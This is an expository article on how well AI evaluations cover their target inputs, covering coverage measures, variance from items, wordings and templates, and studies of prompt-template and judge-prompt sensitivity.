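# How well AI evaluations cover the inputs they are meant to represent

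## What an evaluation samples and what coverage means

In an AI evaluation, an evaluator gives a model a set of inputs, scores its responses and draws a conclusion about how the model behaves. Companies use evaluations to compare models and to decide whether a new one is safe to release. The test usually contains between a few dozen and several thousand inputs, but the conclusion is about a far larger set. When a developer reports that a model solved 85% of 500 arithmetic problems, readers want to know how well it will solve their own problems that aren't among the 500.

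The property is what the evaluator wants to measure, such as arithmetic skill, a political leaning or a tendency to deceive. The target distribution is the set of inputs the evaluator wants to draw conclusions about, and how often each occurs. Coverage is how much of the target distribution the tested inputs represent.

In January 2024, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, listed coverage among the open problems in *We Need A ‘Science of Evals’*. It asked whether evaluations broadly cover the distribution in question, whether any technique can secure wide coverage "at different levels of abstraction", and whether anyone can quantify their confidence in that coverage. Its examples of these levels were rewording a question and asking an entirely different question about the same property. It described an evaluation with one prompt and no paraphrases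 as having minimal coverage.

### Levels of variation

Suppose the property being evaluated is arithmetic skill, and a benchmark (a published set of test questions with a scoring rule) contains the problem "Pencils cost $2 for three. How much do 12 pencils cost?" This problem is one item, and it remains the same item when reworded. The benchmark places every item in the same instruction template, a fixed text and layout. Here the template is the sentence "Solve the problem and give only the final number", with the label "Question:" before the item and "Answer:" after it. An evaluator can vary the input at seven levels.

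| What changes | Example | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | "Q:" replaces "Question:" | The instruction, the question and the answer |
| Instruction wording | "Reply with a single number" | The question and the answer |
| Question wording | "If three pencils cost $2, what is the price of 12?" | The quantities, the calculation and the answer |
| Values | Pencils cost $4 for five, and the buyer wants 20 | The sentence and the steps; the answer moves from $8 to $16 |
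| Question | "A film starts at 7:50 pm and lasts 95 minutes. When does it end?" | The property, and the form of a short problem with one right answer |
| Task form or setting | The model searches a folder of invoices for a wrong total | The property |
| Source of the inputs | A user pastes in a restaurant bill and asks how to split it | Nothing by design: users decide what to ask and how often |

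Altering the layout or instructions of a benchmark alters its template, which changes every item at once. Paraphrasing rewords one item at a time and keeps its meaning and correct answer. A different-question test uses a new question, with its own content, about the same property. Production traffic consists of users' real conversations with a released model.

An evaluator can check that the variants in the upper rows of the table belong together. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) counts a change as meaning-preserving if it leaves the expected answer the same and removes no information that the question needs. A language model checked 100 examples for each pairing of benchmark and type of change, and human experts labelled a smaller number of examples from the riskier types of change, such as typos and missing words. All the crucial information survived in 99.8% of the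 judged cases. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) uses a stricter condition, under which two versions of a prompt count as variants only if they share the task, the inserted content, the answer format, the amount of reasoning and the scoring method. Adding a request to think step by step fails that condition because it may change what the test measures.

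When only the values in a problem change, a program can still check the new version by computing its answer. This check isn't available for a different question. The claim that the pencil problem and the film problem measure one skill is a hypothesis, and testing it takes data from many items or many models. Checking is harder still for properties without a correct answer, such as political leaning, where even the claim that two wordings are equivalent depends on readers agreeing that they mean the same thing.

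### Three measures of coverage

Apollo Research's post describes coverage in one place as a share of the system's potential "input space" and in another as coverage of a "distribution". These descriptions give different numbers. Suppose users' arithmetic requests fall into 100 kinds, the 40 most common kinds make up 97% of requests, and an evaluator writes one item for each of those 40. Coverage is then 40% if measured as a share of the kinds and 97% if measured as a share of the requests.

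Measured as breadth of the input space, coverage is 40 kinds out of 100. This figure doesn't depend on how often each kind occurs, but it does depend on how the evaluator divides inputs into kinds, and a finer division would give a different percentage. Counting individual inputs avoids the division but gives a useless answer. *Can We Count on LLMs?* (Ball, Chen and Herley, 2024) tested GPT-4 on counting how often a word appears in a list. There are 2^20 possible lists of 20 entries when each entry is one of two words, a little over a million. The paper's 500 random lists cover about 0.05% of these, yet they are enough to estimate accuracy over all of them to within 4.4 percentage points either way.

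Coverage can also be measured by how closely a test matches the frequencies of real use. The 40-item test does badly on this measure, because each kind of question contributes one fortieth of the score even if bill-splitting makes up a fifth of what users ask. This mismatch can change the score considerably. If a model answers 95% of unit conversions and 60% of word problems correctly, it scores 77.5% on a test with equal numbers of each. Users who ask for conversions nine times out of ten, and word problems otherwise, would get correct answers 91.5% of the time. Sampling recorded conversations matches these frequencies directly, at least for the period and users the records cover.

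The share of probability already seen is the chance that the next request is of a kind that appears at least once in the test. In the example it is 97%, although the breadth is only 40% and the frequencies match poorly. The test provides no direct evidence on the other 3%, or 30,000 requests in every million. This measure suits a search for unknown failures because it accounts for the kinds of request the evaluator has not yet seen. However, one request of a given kind may not be enough to learn how the model handles that kind.

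Which measure matters depends on the claim. Apollo Research asks evaluators to state whether they are testing average-case or worst-case behaviour. An average-case claim concerns the model's mean score when inputs occur as often as they do in the target distribution. A worst-case claim concerns the most harmful result that any input can produce, however rare that input is. The post's example of a guarantee, that a bad outcome is less likely than 1 in 10,000 under normal use, is an average-case claim even though the outcome is severe, because it concerns frequency. A random sample can support that guarantee, but it cannot establish that no input produces the bad outcome, which a single counterexample would refute. Evaluators testing worst-case claims therefore search for bad inputs, and covering a wide range of inputs matters more for this than matching the target frequencies.

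In tests of dangerous capabilities, the worst case is the model's best performance. Apollo Research notes that Google's Gemini Ultra set a record on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of general knowledge, with a new prompting technique, and that Microsoft's Medprompt technique narrowly beat that record days later. An evaluator who records a low score under one prompt therefore has to consider whether a better prompt would have raised it, and averaging over ten ordinary wordings does not answer that question.

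### The error of a mean score

Statistics can quantify the uncertainty in claims about average performance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as random draws from a much larger, unseen population, and the benchmark score as an estimate of the mean score over that population. The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and that mean. If the evaluation were repeated many times with newly drawn questions, an interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score would contain the population mean about 95% of the time.

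Wordings fit into the same scheme. An evaluator draws n items at random and writes m wordings of each, independently for each item. Let V_item be the variance between items, that is, how much the items' own average scores differ because some are harder than others. Let V_wording be the variance within an item, from one wording to the next. Then:

variance of the mean score = V_item/n + V_wording/(nm)

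The standard error is the square root of the variance. Adding items shrinks both terms of the variance, while adding wordings shrinks only the second, which comes from differences between wordings. Miller derives a formula of the same shape for repeated answers to one unchanged question, where the second term comes from the randomness of the model's output. Wording effects and output randomness are easy to confuse in practice. Romanou and colleagues split the variance of benchmark scores into an item part and a prompt part, but they ran each prompt only once, so the prompt part also includes output randomness. They describe it as an upper bound.

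If a model gets 70% of items right, its right-or-wrong scores have a total variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, which might split into V_item = 0.15 and V_wording = 0.06. With 200 items in one wording each, the standard error of the mean is √(0.21/200), or 3.2 percentage points. Ten wordings of each item, for 2,000 answers in total, would lower it to 2.8 points. Even unlimited wordings would leave 2.7 points, because the differences between items remain. Using 2,000 items in one wording each would also take 2,000 answers, but would lower the standard error to 1.0 point.

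That result depends on the ratio of the two variances. In an example of Miller's, where the items' difficulty spreads evenly from impossible to trivial, the variance within items is twice the variance between them, and repeated answers can remove up to two-thirds of the total. The result also depends on how long it takes to write a new item compared with rewording an old one. A competent writer can reword a physics problem in a minute, while a new research-level problem may take an expert days. Messing tested the trade-off on MMLU with a limited pool of questions. A plan based on the estimated variances added new questions first, and new prompt wordings only once the pool was empty. At large budgets, its error was about half that of a plan that used every question in a single wording and then had nothing left to vary.

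The formula also shows why it is wrong to treat rewordings of the same item as independent questions, which is a common mistake. For 200 items in ten wordings each, this naive calculation uses 2,000 scores and gives a standard error of 1.0 point, when the correct figure is 2.8. Statisticians call such groups of related questions clusters, and they compute clustered standard errors, which account for the correlation between scores within each group. Miller compared the two calculations on real scores of Anthropic's models. DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and its clustered standard error was 1.34 points, against a naive 0.44. By that ratio, the 9,622 questions carry about as much information as 1,000 unrelated ones. MGSM contains 250 school mathematics problems in ten languages each, and its clustered standard error was 1.9 times the naive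 one. On RACE-H, which has about three questions per passage, the two differed by only 10%.

### Conditions that every item shares

So far, each item had its own independently drawn wordings, but all the items share the same instruction template. A template that lowers the model's score does so across the items, so its effect does not average out as items are added. The variance of the mean therefore gains a third term, V_template/k, where k is the number of templates. If scores vary across reasonable templates with a standard deviation of 2 points, V_template is 0.02 squared, or 0.0004.

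| Items | Wordings per item | Answers | Standard error within one template | Standard error over templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 3.2 points | 3.8 points |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 2.8 points | 3.4 points |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 1.0 point | 2.2 points |

Adding more items cannot bring the error in the last column below 2 points. Dividing the same 2,000 items among ten templates, 200 to each, reduces the error to 1.2 points.

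An evaluator who leaves the template out of the calculation gets a less reliable confidence interval as the benchmark grows. If template effects follow a normal distribution, the supposed 95% interval contains the mean over all templates about 90% of the time with 200 items. With 2,000 items, the figure falls to about 63%, because the interval is much narrower but its centre is just as far off. Messing reports the same pattern in simulations and in data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of two models. The 2 points are only an illustration, and Messing's own test on MMLU found a narrower spread than the example assumes, with accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3% across four versions of the prompt. In Messing's analysis of a safety benchmark, prompt wording by itself hardly mattered, but the choice of grading model, which is also a condition that all items share,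 accounted for 44% of the variance.

This way of splitting up variance comes from generalizability theory, a statistical theory of testing that psychologists developed for human examinations and raters. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) frames the question as how far a score from one set of conditions carries over to other conditions the researcher would have accepted equally well. Repeating a test under one prompt on one model answers this question only for that prompt and model, however well the repetitions agree.

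Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, applied the theory to AI agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools. An agent needs a scaffold, the surrounding program that gives the model its tools and turns its output into actions. Their data cover 22 benchmarks, and each of the nine in the main collection used only two or three scaffolds. They measured reliability on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that a ranking would come out the same under new conditions. Rankings of complete systems, a model together with its scaffold, reached 0.94 to 0.99. Rankings of models alone ranged from 0.15 to 0.84, because some models gain more than others from a particular scaffold. Adding infinitely many tasks of the same sort would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.097. But spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine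 benchmarks instead of one was projected to raise reliability from 0.44 to 0.75 for rankings across diverse tasks.

A template or scaffold distorts a comparison between models only to the extent that its effect differs between them. If it lowers every model's score by 2 points, their order stays the same. The effect of item difficulty also partly cancels when two models answer the same items. By Miller's formula, if two models' question scores are equally spread out, a correlation of 0.5 between them halves the variance of their difference compared with uncorrelated scores.

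### The population behind the error bar

All these calculations assume that the items are a random sample from some larger population. In *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1973), the psychologist Herbert Clark criticized his own field for ignoring that assumption. Psychologists who studied language sampled both people and words, but they usually computed their statistics as though they had sampled only the people.

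Ball and colleagues retell a thought experiment that Clark used, from an earlier paper by Edmund Coleman. One researcher believes that people handle nouns better than verbs in some task, such as spelling, and another believes the reverse. In fact, there is no difference. The first researcher picks some nouns and verbs at random, tests a group of people on them and finds a significant advantage for nouns, because these nouns happened to be easy. The second picks other words and finds a significant advantage for verbs. Both findings would hold up with new participants if each researcher kept the same words. Testing more people would only make the researchers surer about those words, and neither result supports a conclusion about nouns and verbs in general. The researchers are wrong to treat the words as a fixed effect, as if they were the whole population of interest. The words are a random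 effect, because they are a sample that could have been different.

Clark, in *Common ground, grounding, and collaboration*, a later summary of his research, calls the resulting statistical claims "not just false but often wildly exaggerated". Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated such experiments and found that in extreme cases the standard tests raised false alarms at least ten times as often as intended. A test meant to raise false alarms 5% of the time would then do so at least half the time. *The generalizability crisis* (2020) extends the criticism to experimental tasks and research sites, because psychologists also generalise across these without modelling them as samples.

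In an AI evaluation, repeated runs of the model take the place of participants in a human study. Running the same 200 items a hundred times gives a precise estimate of the model's score on those items, but not on any others. Ball and colleagues showed how much the choice of content can matter, even for a skill as simple as counting. GPT-4 counted correctly 48% of the time on lists of 20 entries made up of "mango" and "peach". Accuracy was 30% when the words were "airedale" and "aspidistra", and 31% when the original words appeared in a 70:30 mixture. Rewording the request raised it to 76%. Each condition had 500 trials and a nominal margin of error of about 4 points. That margin was correct for one list composition and one wording, but it was only a lower bound on the margin for GPT-4's general ability to count. The model is now several generations old, so the sizes of these gaps are only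 of historical interest, but an evaluator who tested only the first kind of list could not have detected them from the usual margin-of-error calculation.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a February 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set. The two estimates can be the same number, but the intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they account for the choice of questions as well as the randomness of the model's answers, which is the only source of uncertainty in benchmark accuracy. Keller and colleagues ran 22 models on three benchmarks. On one of them, a set of difficult science questions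 called GPQA-Diamond, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, according to NIST's announcement, *New Report*. A buyer who mistakes a difference in benchmark accuracy for one in generalized accuracy could choose a model for an advantage that would disappear on a new set of questions.

The usual textbook error bar, the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of the number of questions, is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. Keller and colleagues recommend a regression model that estimates each question's difficulty and each AI model's ability together. It gives narrower intervals but requires more assumptions, some of which the evaluator can check against the data. It also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on a single question. AI models scored about 83% on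 average on two tasks from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, one with word problems about small tables and one on whether arguments are logically valid. Results for the same question were consistent on the table problems and varied more on the logic task, while differences between questions were larger on the table problems. By the variance formula, extra repetitions would therefore improve precision more on the logic task.

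Generalized accuracy describes performance only on questions similar to those in the test. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) refers to a "question universe" and states that conclusions should carry over to a new test whose questions have the same distribution of difficulty. But people who build benchmarks usually write questions or copy them from examinations, then drop those that are too easy or that are hard to grade. They rarely draw questions at random from a list of everything users might ask. The questions in a benchmark are therefore plausibly a sample only of what the same people would produce by the same procedure. Hardy and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own results, noting that reliability over new tasks like those in a benchmark does not establish that the benchmark represents real uses.

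The gap between that population and the target distribution is a bias, which the variance formula does not include. In the earlier example, a test with equal numbers of unit conversions and word problems gave a score of 77.5%, while users would have seen 91.5%. With 2,000 items, the standard error would be about 1 point, but the score would still be 14 points too low. Adding 20,000 items in the same proportions would cut the standard error to about a third and leave the 14-point bias unchanged.

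## Changing the instruction template of a benchmark

The more scores vary between instruction templates that mean the same thing, the more error a benchmark's shared template adds. In 2023 and 2024, researchers found that scores varied greatly between such templates. Later work traced much of this variation to the methods evaluators used to score the answers. Many evaluators now use model judges instead, but the scores these judges give also depend on how their own instructions are worded.

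### Early measurements

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varied only the layout of the prompts. They wrote a grammar, a set of rules that generates prompt formats from a few parts: labels such as "Passage" and "Answer", the punctuation after each label, the spacing between fields, capitalization, and the symbols that number the answer options. The grammar can turn "Answer:" into "ANSWER:" or "(A)" into "[A]", but it never rewords the question. They tested mostly open models, such as Meta's LLaMA-2, on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with a few solved examples in each prompt.

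For each task, they drew ten formats at random and measured the spread, which is the gap between the highest and lowest accuracy. The median spread was 7.5 percentage points. Later papers usually quote the most extreme result, a spread of 76 points from LLaMA-2-13B. If scores under different formats are normally distributed, the range of ten random draws averages about 3.1 standard deviations, so a spread of 7.5 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2.4 points, close to the 2 points assumed in the earlier variance example. On a fifth of the tasks, the spread was at least 15 points in every LLaMA-2 setting. Larger models, more solved examples and instruction tuning (training a model to follow instructions) did not remove the effect.

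Sclar and colleagues found that a format that suited one model often did not suit another, so the effect of format did not cancel when they compared models. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points under one format, the other model led by at least 2 points under another format 14% of the time. In 76% of these reversals, both results were statistically significant on 1,000 test examples, so a researcher who tested under only one of the formats would have had no reason to doubt the result.

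Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, changed the wording of the instructions instead of the layout. They used GPT-3.5-Turbo to generate more than 200 paraphrases of the instructions for each task, and a member of the group checked them all by hand. About 90% of the paraphrases were correct for LMentry, a benchmark of simple language exercises such as finding a rhyme, and 84% for BIG-Bench Hard. Including a third benchmark with human-written paraphrases, the study covered 20 models, 39 tasks and about 6.5 million combinations of model, template and example.

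Mizrahi and colleagues compared the rankings using Kendall's W, which is 1 if every template ranks the models in the same order and approaches 0 as the orders become unrelated. W was between 0.27 and 0.54 on the ten LMentry tasks and between 0.63 and 0.87 on the fifteen BIG-Bench Hard tasks. On one BIG-Bench Hard task, T0pp came first under one paraphrase and ninth under another. Replacing the word "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the performance of Flan-T5-large by 28% on average but raised that of Flan-T5-XL, a bigger model from the same family, by 46%.

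Some of this reordering is probably noise. Each template had only 100 examples per task, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 5 points, enough for two similar models to change places by chance. But chance does not explain all of it, because a significance test found differences between templates on 21 of the 25 tasks with machine-written paraphrases. Both studies also used strict scoring. Mizrahi and colleagues counted a BIG-Bench answer as correct only if it matched the expected string exactly, and Sclar and colleagues mainly compared the probabilities that a model assigned to the permitted answers.

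Mizrahi and colleagues concluded that evaluators should test many templates and summarise the results to suit their purpose. A company tuning its prompt for one application needs the score under the best template, while someone judging a model's general reliability needs the average. The choice can change which model looks better. On LMentry, models derived from LLaMA matched those derived from Google's T5 under each model's best template but fell behind on average, because they did badly on many of the templates.

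### Estimating scores over many templates

MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so running every question under 100 templates would require 1.4 million answers from each model. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced PromptEval, which collects a small share of these answers and predicts the rest.

PromptEval adapts a statistical model from educational testing, where examiners have to compare pupils who sat different questions. It gives each template i a quality θ_i and each item j a difficulty β_j, and assumes that

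probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − β_j))

A template with quality 1 then has an 88% chance of success on an item of difficulty −1 and a 27% chance on one of difficulty 2. The evaluator picks template-item pairs at random, keeping the number of tests per template and per item roughly equal, and fits all the qualities and difficulties together. A template's estimated score combines its actual results on the tested items with the predicted probabilities for the rest.

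PromptEval fits the results from all templates together, so each template's estimate also draws on results from the others. Suppose template A yields correct answers on eight of its ten sampled items and template B on six of its ten. Simple averages would put A ahead by 20 points. But if nearly every other template also yielded correct answers on A's items and wrong answers on B's, PromptEval would treat A's items as easier and might rate B higher. It can also use features of the templates, such as punctuation or a numerical summary of the text, so that results from similar templates inform each other's estimates.

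On MMLU, Polo and colleagues accurately estimated the distribution of scores over 100 templates using only as many model answers as two runs of the benchmark, or 2% of what running every template would require. They suggest reading the median as typical performance, the 95th percentile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5th percentile as what an inexperienced user might get. The median took the fewest answers to estimate and the extremes took more, so worst-case claims require more data. The formula also assumes that a better template helps on every item, so it cannot represent a template that helps with algebra but hurts with geometry.

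Their full data on 15 open models offer early evidence that average scores vary less than the scores that make them up. Templates made little difference to scores averaged over MMLU's 57 subjects, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first under every template. Within a single subject, however, the gap between the best and worst template was around 10 points for most models. An evaluator interested only in professional law, for example, would see a much larger template effect than the overall score suggests.

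PromptEval requires a fixed pool of templates and does not determine how large the pool should be. *ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by treating the templates as a random sample from all changes that preserve the meaning, and estimates how many times an evaluator has to resample the prompt to get a meaningful result. It tested five leading models of the time and found that even GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were substantially sensitive to these changes. By the variance formula, if scores differ between templates with a standard deviation of 2 points, four templates are enough to reduce the template part of the error to 1 point, but if the standard deviation is 5 points, it takes 25.

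Tests of dangerous capabilities often depend on finding the single best template, which is harder than estimating an average. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) ranked a set of prompts repeatedly under different random seeds. Even with 200 examples, the prompt that won most often typically came first in no more than 60% of the repetitions. The winner could keep changing even when the overall order was fairly stable. If the leading prompts have nearly equal scores, picking the wrong one lowers the score only slightly. But the winning score is then likely to be partly due to luck, so an evaluator should test the winning prompt again on new examples before reporting its score as the model's best performance.

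### How scoring rules create apparent sensitivity

Hua, Tang and colleagues argued in *Flaw or Artifact?* (September 2025) that most of the reported sensitivity came from the scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates each and scored the results in two ways. For three multiple-choice benchmarks, the conventional method was log-likelihood scoring. A program reads the probability the model assigns to each option as the next piece of text and takes the most probable option as the model's choice, so the model doesn't write an answer. The alternative was to use Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash as a judge. It received the question, the correct answer and the tested model's written response, and decided whether the response matched the correct answer.

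The largest contrast was on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Under log-likelihood scoring, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the model judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 percentage points. The lowest log-likelihood score is about what guessing among four options would give, which suggests that the method had stopped measuring knowledge of science. One of the 12 templates instructs the model to reply "I have chosen option" followed by its choice. A model that complies would start with "I", so the probabilities of the options as the next text may predict its eventual choice poorly.

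A template can change a model's score by changing only how the model words its answer. NarrativeQA, a benchmark of questions about stories, usually scores answers by their overlap with a reference answer. Suppose the reference is "50 years", and a model writes "50 years" under one template and "Fifty years" under another. The first answer scores 1 and the second scores 0.5, because only one of its two words matches. The template then appears to have a large effect, although the model gave the same answer both times. The NarrativeQA templates in this study imitated a quiz show, a court deposition and a crime novel, among other things, and such differences in style could easily influence whether a model writes a number as a word.

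Better scoring also made rankings more consistent. The table gives the average rank correlation between pairs of templates, where 1 means that the models rank in the same order under both templates. Each row compares the two scoring methods on the same models.

| Benchmark | Models | Conventional scoring | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
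| GPQA Diamond | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 4 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The last row suggests that a model judge is not essential. For MATH, a set of competition problems, the conventional program checks whether simplified algebraic expressions are equivalent, and it was just as stable as the judge. The GPQA Diamond result supports the argument less. With four models, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8, so an average of 0.50 means the order still changed considerably. Hua and colleagues also report 0.90 for this benchmark, but that figure includes three commercial models they could not score by log-likelihood.

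The improvement also appears in an older model. When Hua and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B-Chat, from the generation that Sclar and colleagues had studied, the standard deviation fell from 14 points to 2 with the model judge. Scoring therefore probably inflated the earlier results too, but this isn't proven, because the tasks were different and Sclar and colleagues mostly used models without instruction tuning. Sclar and colleagues found even larger spreads when they scored the written output by its opening words instead of using probabilities, but that method is also strict about form.

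Hua and colleagues then checked whether the model judge's grading masked real changes. For each benchmark, three students graded one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. Across the six benchmarks, 73% of questions got the same verdict, right or wrong, under every template. The share was 88% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, and 52% on GPQA Diamond. Overall, the students' majority verdicts agreed closely with the model judge's.

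Hua and colleagues conclude from these figures that templates hardly matter, and the figures support this for average scores. But they also mean that on 27% of questions, at least one template changed whether the answer was right. The models ran without random sampling, so ordinary randomness in their output does not explain these changes. The average stays stable because some answers improve while others get worse. A standard deviation of half a point therefore does not show whether a model answers a particular question reliably. Brittlebench, which alters individual questions, still found accuracy losses of up to 12% in leading models in 2026.

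### More phrasings of the answer options

Log-likelihood scoring remains common because it takes little compute and works on models without instruction tuning. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (Janeiro, Videau and colleagues, 2026) keeps this scoring in its method, ParaEval, which varies the wording of the answer options and leaves the template unchanged. ParaEval generates several phrasings of each correct and incorrect option, then scores the option by the probability of its most likely phrasing. In one science question, the models gave a higher score to "Streak test" than to the description "Drag an edge of the mineral across a tile".

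To test this, Janeiro and colleagues trained one set of models on English text and another on a Spanish machine translation of the same text, then tested each in its own language. Both sets had learned from the same information in different wordings, so they reasoned that any difference in scores should come mostly from the measurement. On ARC-Easy, a simpler set of science questions, the English model with one billion parameters led the Spanish one by 2.3 points when each answer option had only its original wording. The lead shrank steadily as the number of phrasings per option grew, reaching 0.5 points at 13 phrasings.

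Translation could have lost some of the knowledge, so the equal-knowledge assumption is only approximate. A second experiment avoided comparing languages by training an English model on text translated into Spanish and back. On ARC-Easy, the correction reduced this model's deficit against the ordinary English model from 2.3 points to 0.1. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations, the correction overshot, turning a 4.4-point deficit into a 1.3-point lead. In open-ended trivia, where the method widens the list of accepted answers, part of the gap between English and Spanish remained.

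In ParaEval, rephrasing only the correct option raised accuracy on ARC-Easy by about 8 points, and rephrasing only the wrong options lowered it by about 12. With both rephrased, the English model's score fell slightly and the Spanish model's rose slightly, so the method does not simply make the test easier. Awkward wording had apparently let the English model reject some wrong options without knowing the answer. Because ParaEval takes the most likely phrasing of each option, its score can support only the claim that the model knows a fact in some form of words. An average over phrasings would be more informative about whether the model would recognise the fact in a user's words.

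### The instructions given to a model judge

Hua and colleagues used essentially one prompt per benchmark to instruct the model judge, so the low standard deviations they report do not reflect any variation from changing the judge's instructions. Swapping the judge for GPT-4o-mini on ARC-Challenge gave nearly the same results for six of the seven models. For the seventh, Gemini 2.0 Flash, the standard deviation across templates was 2 points when it judged its own answers and 0.5 points when GPT-4o-mini judged them.

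*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) measured the effect of the judge's prompt with 25 judges and 880 items that people had already labelled. Each judge received each item under two wordings of the instruction, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?", and then received the same prompts again unchanged. Repeating the prompts separates the effect of wording from random variation. If a judge gives the same verdict on 99% of items under identical prompts and on 94% under different wordings, rewording has reduced agreement by 5 percentage points.

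The average drop was 18.1 points for rating the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, 5.7 for judging whether a statement is factual, 4.5 for choosing the better of two responses and 3.4 for choosing the more relevant of two passages. The five-point scale explains much of the drop for coherence, which shrank to 7.4 points when Bellibatlu and colleagues merged the ratings into high and low. Related models from one company are not independent evidence. After the analysis accounted for this, only the drops for coherence and factuality were clearly above 2 points, the level the study had set as practically important.

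These results replace an earlier version of the study, which Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew. One of its templates had reversed the meaning of the answers, which made a consistent judge appear inconsistent. The new version includes an automatic check for such reversals, but nobody independent has confirmed that the two instructions in each of its 40 pairs call for the same judgement.

Smaller studies found similar effects. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models judge the same ten pairs of responses with two different prompts, 20 times each. The majority verdict changed with the prompt in 5 of the 20 combinations of model and pair. Ten pairs are too few for a reliable rate, the responses were deliberately close in quality, and the second prompt added step-by-step instructions, which would make it a different test under Messing's stricter condition. Polo and colleagues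 estimated how GPT-4o-mini would grade four models of similar ability under 100 judging prompts, and the ranking of the four changed in 36% of them.

These results don't overturn the finding about rigid scoring. The judges in these studies had to assess truth or quality without a reference answer, whereas Hua and colleagues asked theirs only whether a response matched a known correct answer, which is easier, and human graders confirmed the results. The 5.7-point loss for factuality also doesn't measure a shift in the average score, where verdicts that change in opposite directions cancel out. But when a judge has no reference answer, its prompt becomes another condition that all items share, and an evaluator can allow for this by dividing the responses among several judging prompts.

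### Training the model on the test format

One reply to Apollo Research's post objected that fine-tuning, a short additional round of training, would largely remove the sensitivity in its examples. For a multiple-choice test, the evaluator would train the model on a moderate number of similar questions with their correct answers. The model would learn what the format requires, and its score would depend much less on the template. On this view, capability evaluations should move beyond prompting to methods where the prompt's wording hardly matters.

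This objection is strong when the evaluation measures capabilities. The evaluator wants to know the best the model can do, and a modest amount of training on the task is a reasonable way to find out. A determined person with access to the model's weights might do the same. Apollo Research answered that many users can reach a model only through a company's interface and cannot fine-tune it, so it is still useful to know how hard a behaviour is to obtain by prompting.

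Fine-tuning doesn't help in the same way with tendencies, such as a political leaning or a readiness to deceive. Training requires target answers. Arithmetic questions have correct answers to use as targets, but for a political question the evaluator would have to choose the answer, and the model would learn that choice. The evaluator could instead train the model on the format alone, using questions about unrelated subjects. That training might still shift the tendency, and to check, the evaluator would have to compare the model before and after training, using a test that doesn't depend on the template.

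Training the model to give one steady answer in one format would also make the conclusion about a model that users will never use. A claim about a tendency concerns how the released model responds when users phrase requests in their own ways. If a chatbot supports a policy under half of all reasonable wordings and opposes it under the rest, that variation is part of its behaviour, and an evaluator who trained it away would no longer be measuring what users see. A judge also cannot score the responses against a correct answer, because a political question has none. For tendencies, the evaluator therefore has to sample many templates and report how the results vary.

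## Rewording each question of a benchmark

If an evaluator rewords the questions one at a time, instead of changing the template they share, the effects differ between questions and partly cancel in the average score. The main interest is then whether a model that answers one wording of a question correctly also answers the others correctly. Coverage here means how many of the possible ways of asking a question the test includes. It doesn't extend to content, because a test with seven wordings of each question still has the same number of distinct questions, such as 900.

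### Making and checking the rewordings

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, July 2026) used GPT-4.1-mini to write several rewordings of each question. Each request included a hint about structure, such as reordering the clauses or switching between active and passive, or about tone, such as formal, casual or inquisitive.

A program then removed near-copies. It divided the number of words a rewording shared with the original by the length of the shorter text, and discarded the rewording if the result was above 0.8. It would discard "Pencils cost $2 for three. How much would 12 pencils cost?", which differs from the original pencil problem by one word, but keep "If three pencils cost $2, what is the price of 12?", which shares only about half of its words with the original.

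The remaining candidates had to pass two checks of meaning. One model had to judge that the reworded question meant the same as the original. A second model, trained to estimate whether one text follows from another, then scored the pair in both directions, and both scores had to be at least 0.75. Checking both directions helps catch a rewording that drops a condition, because the fuller question may imply the shorter one but not the reverse.

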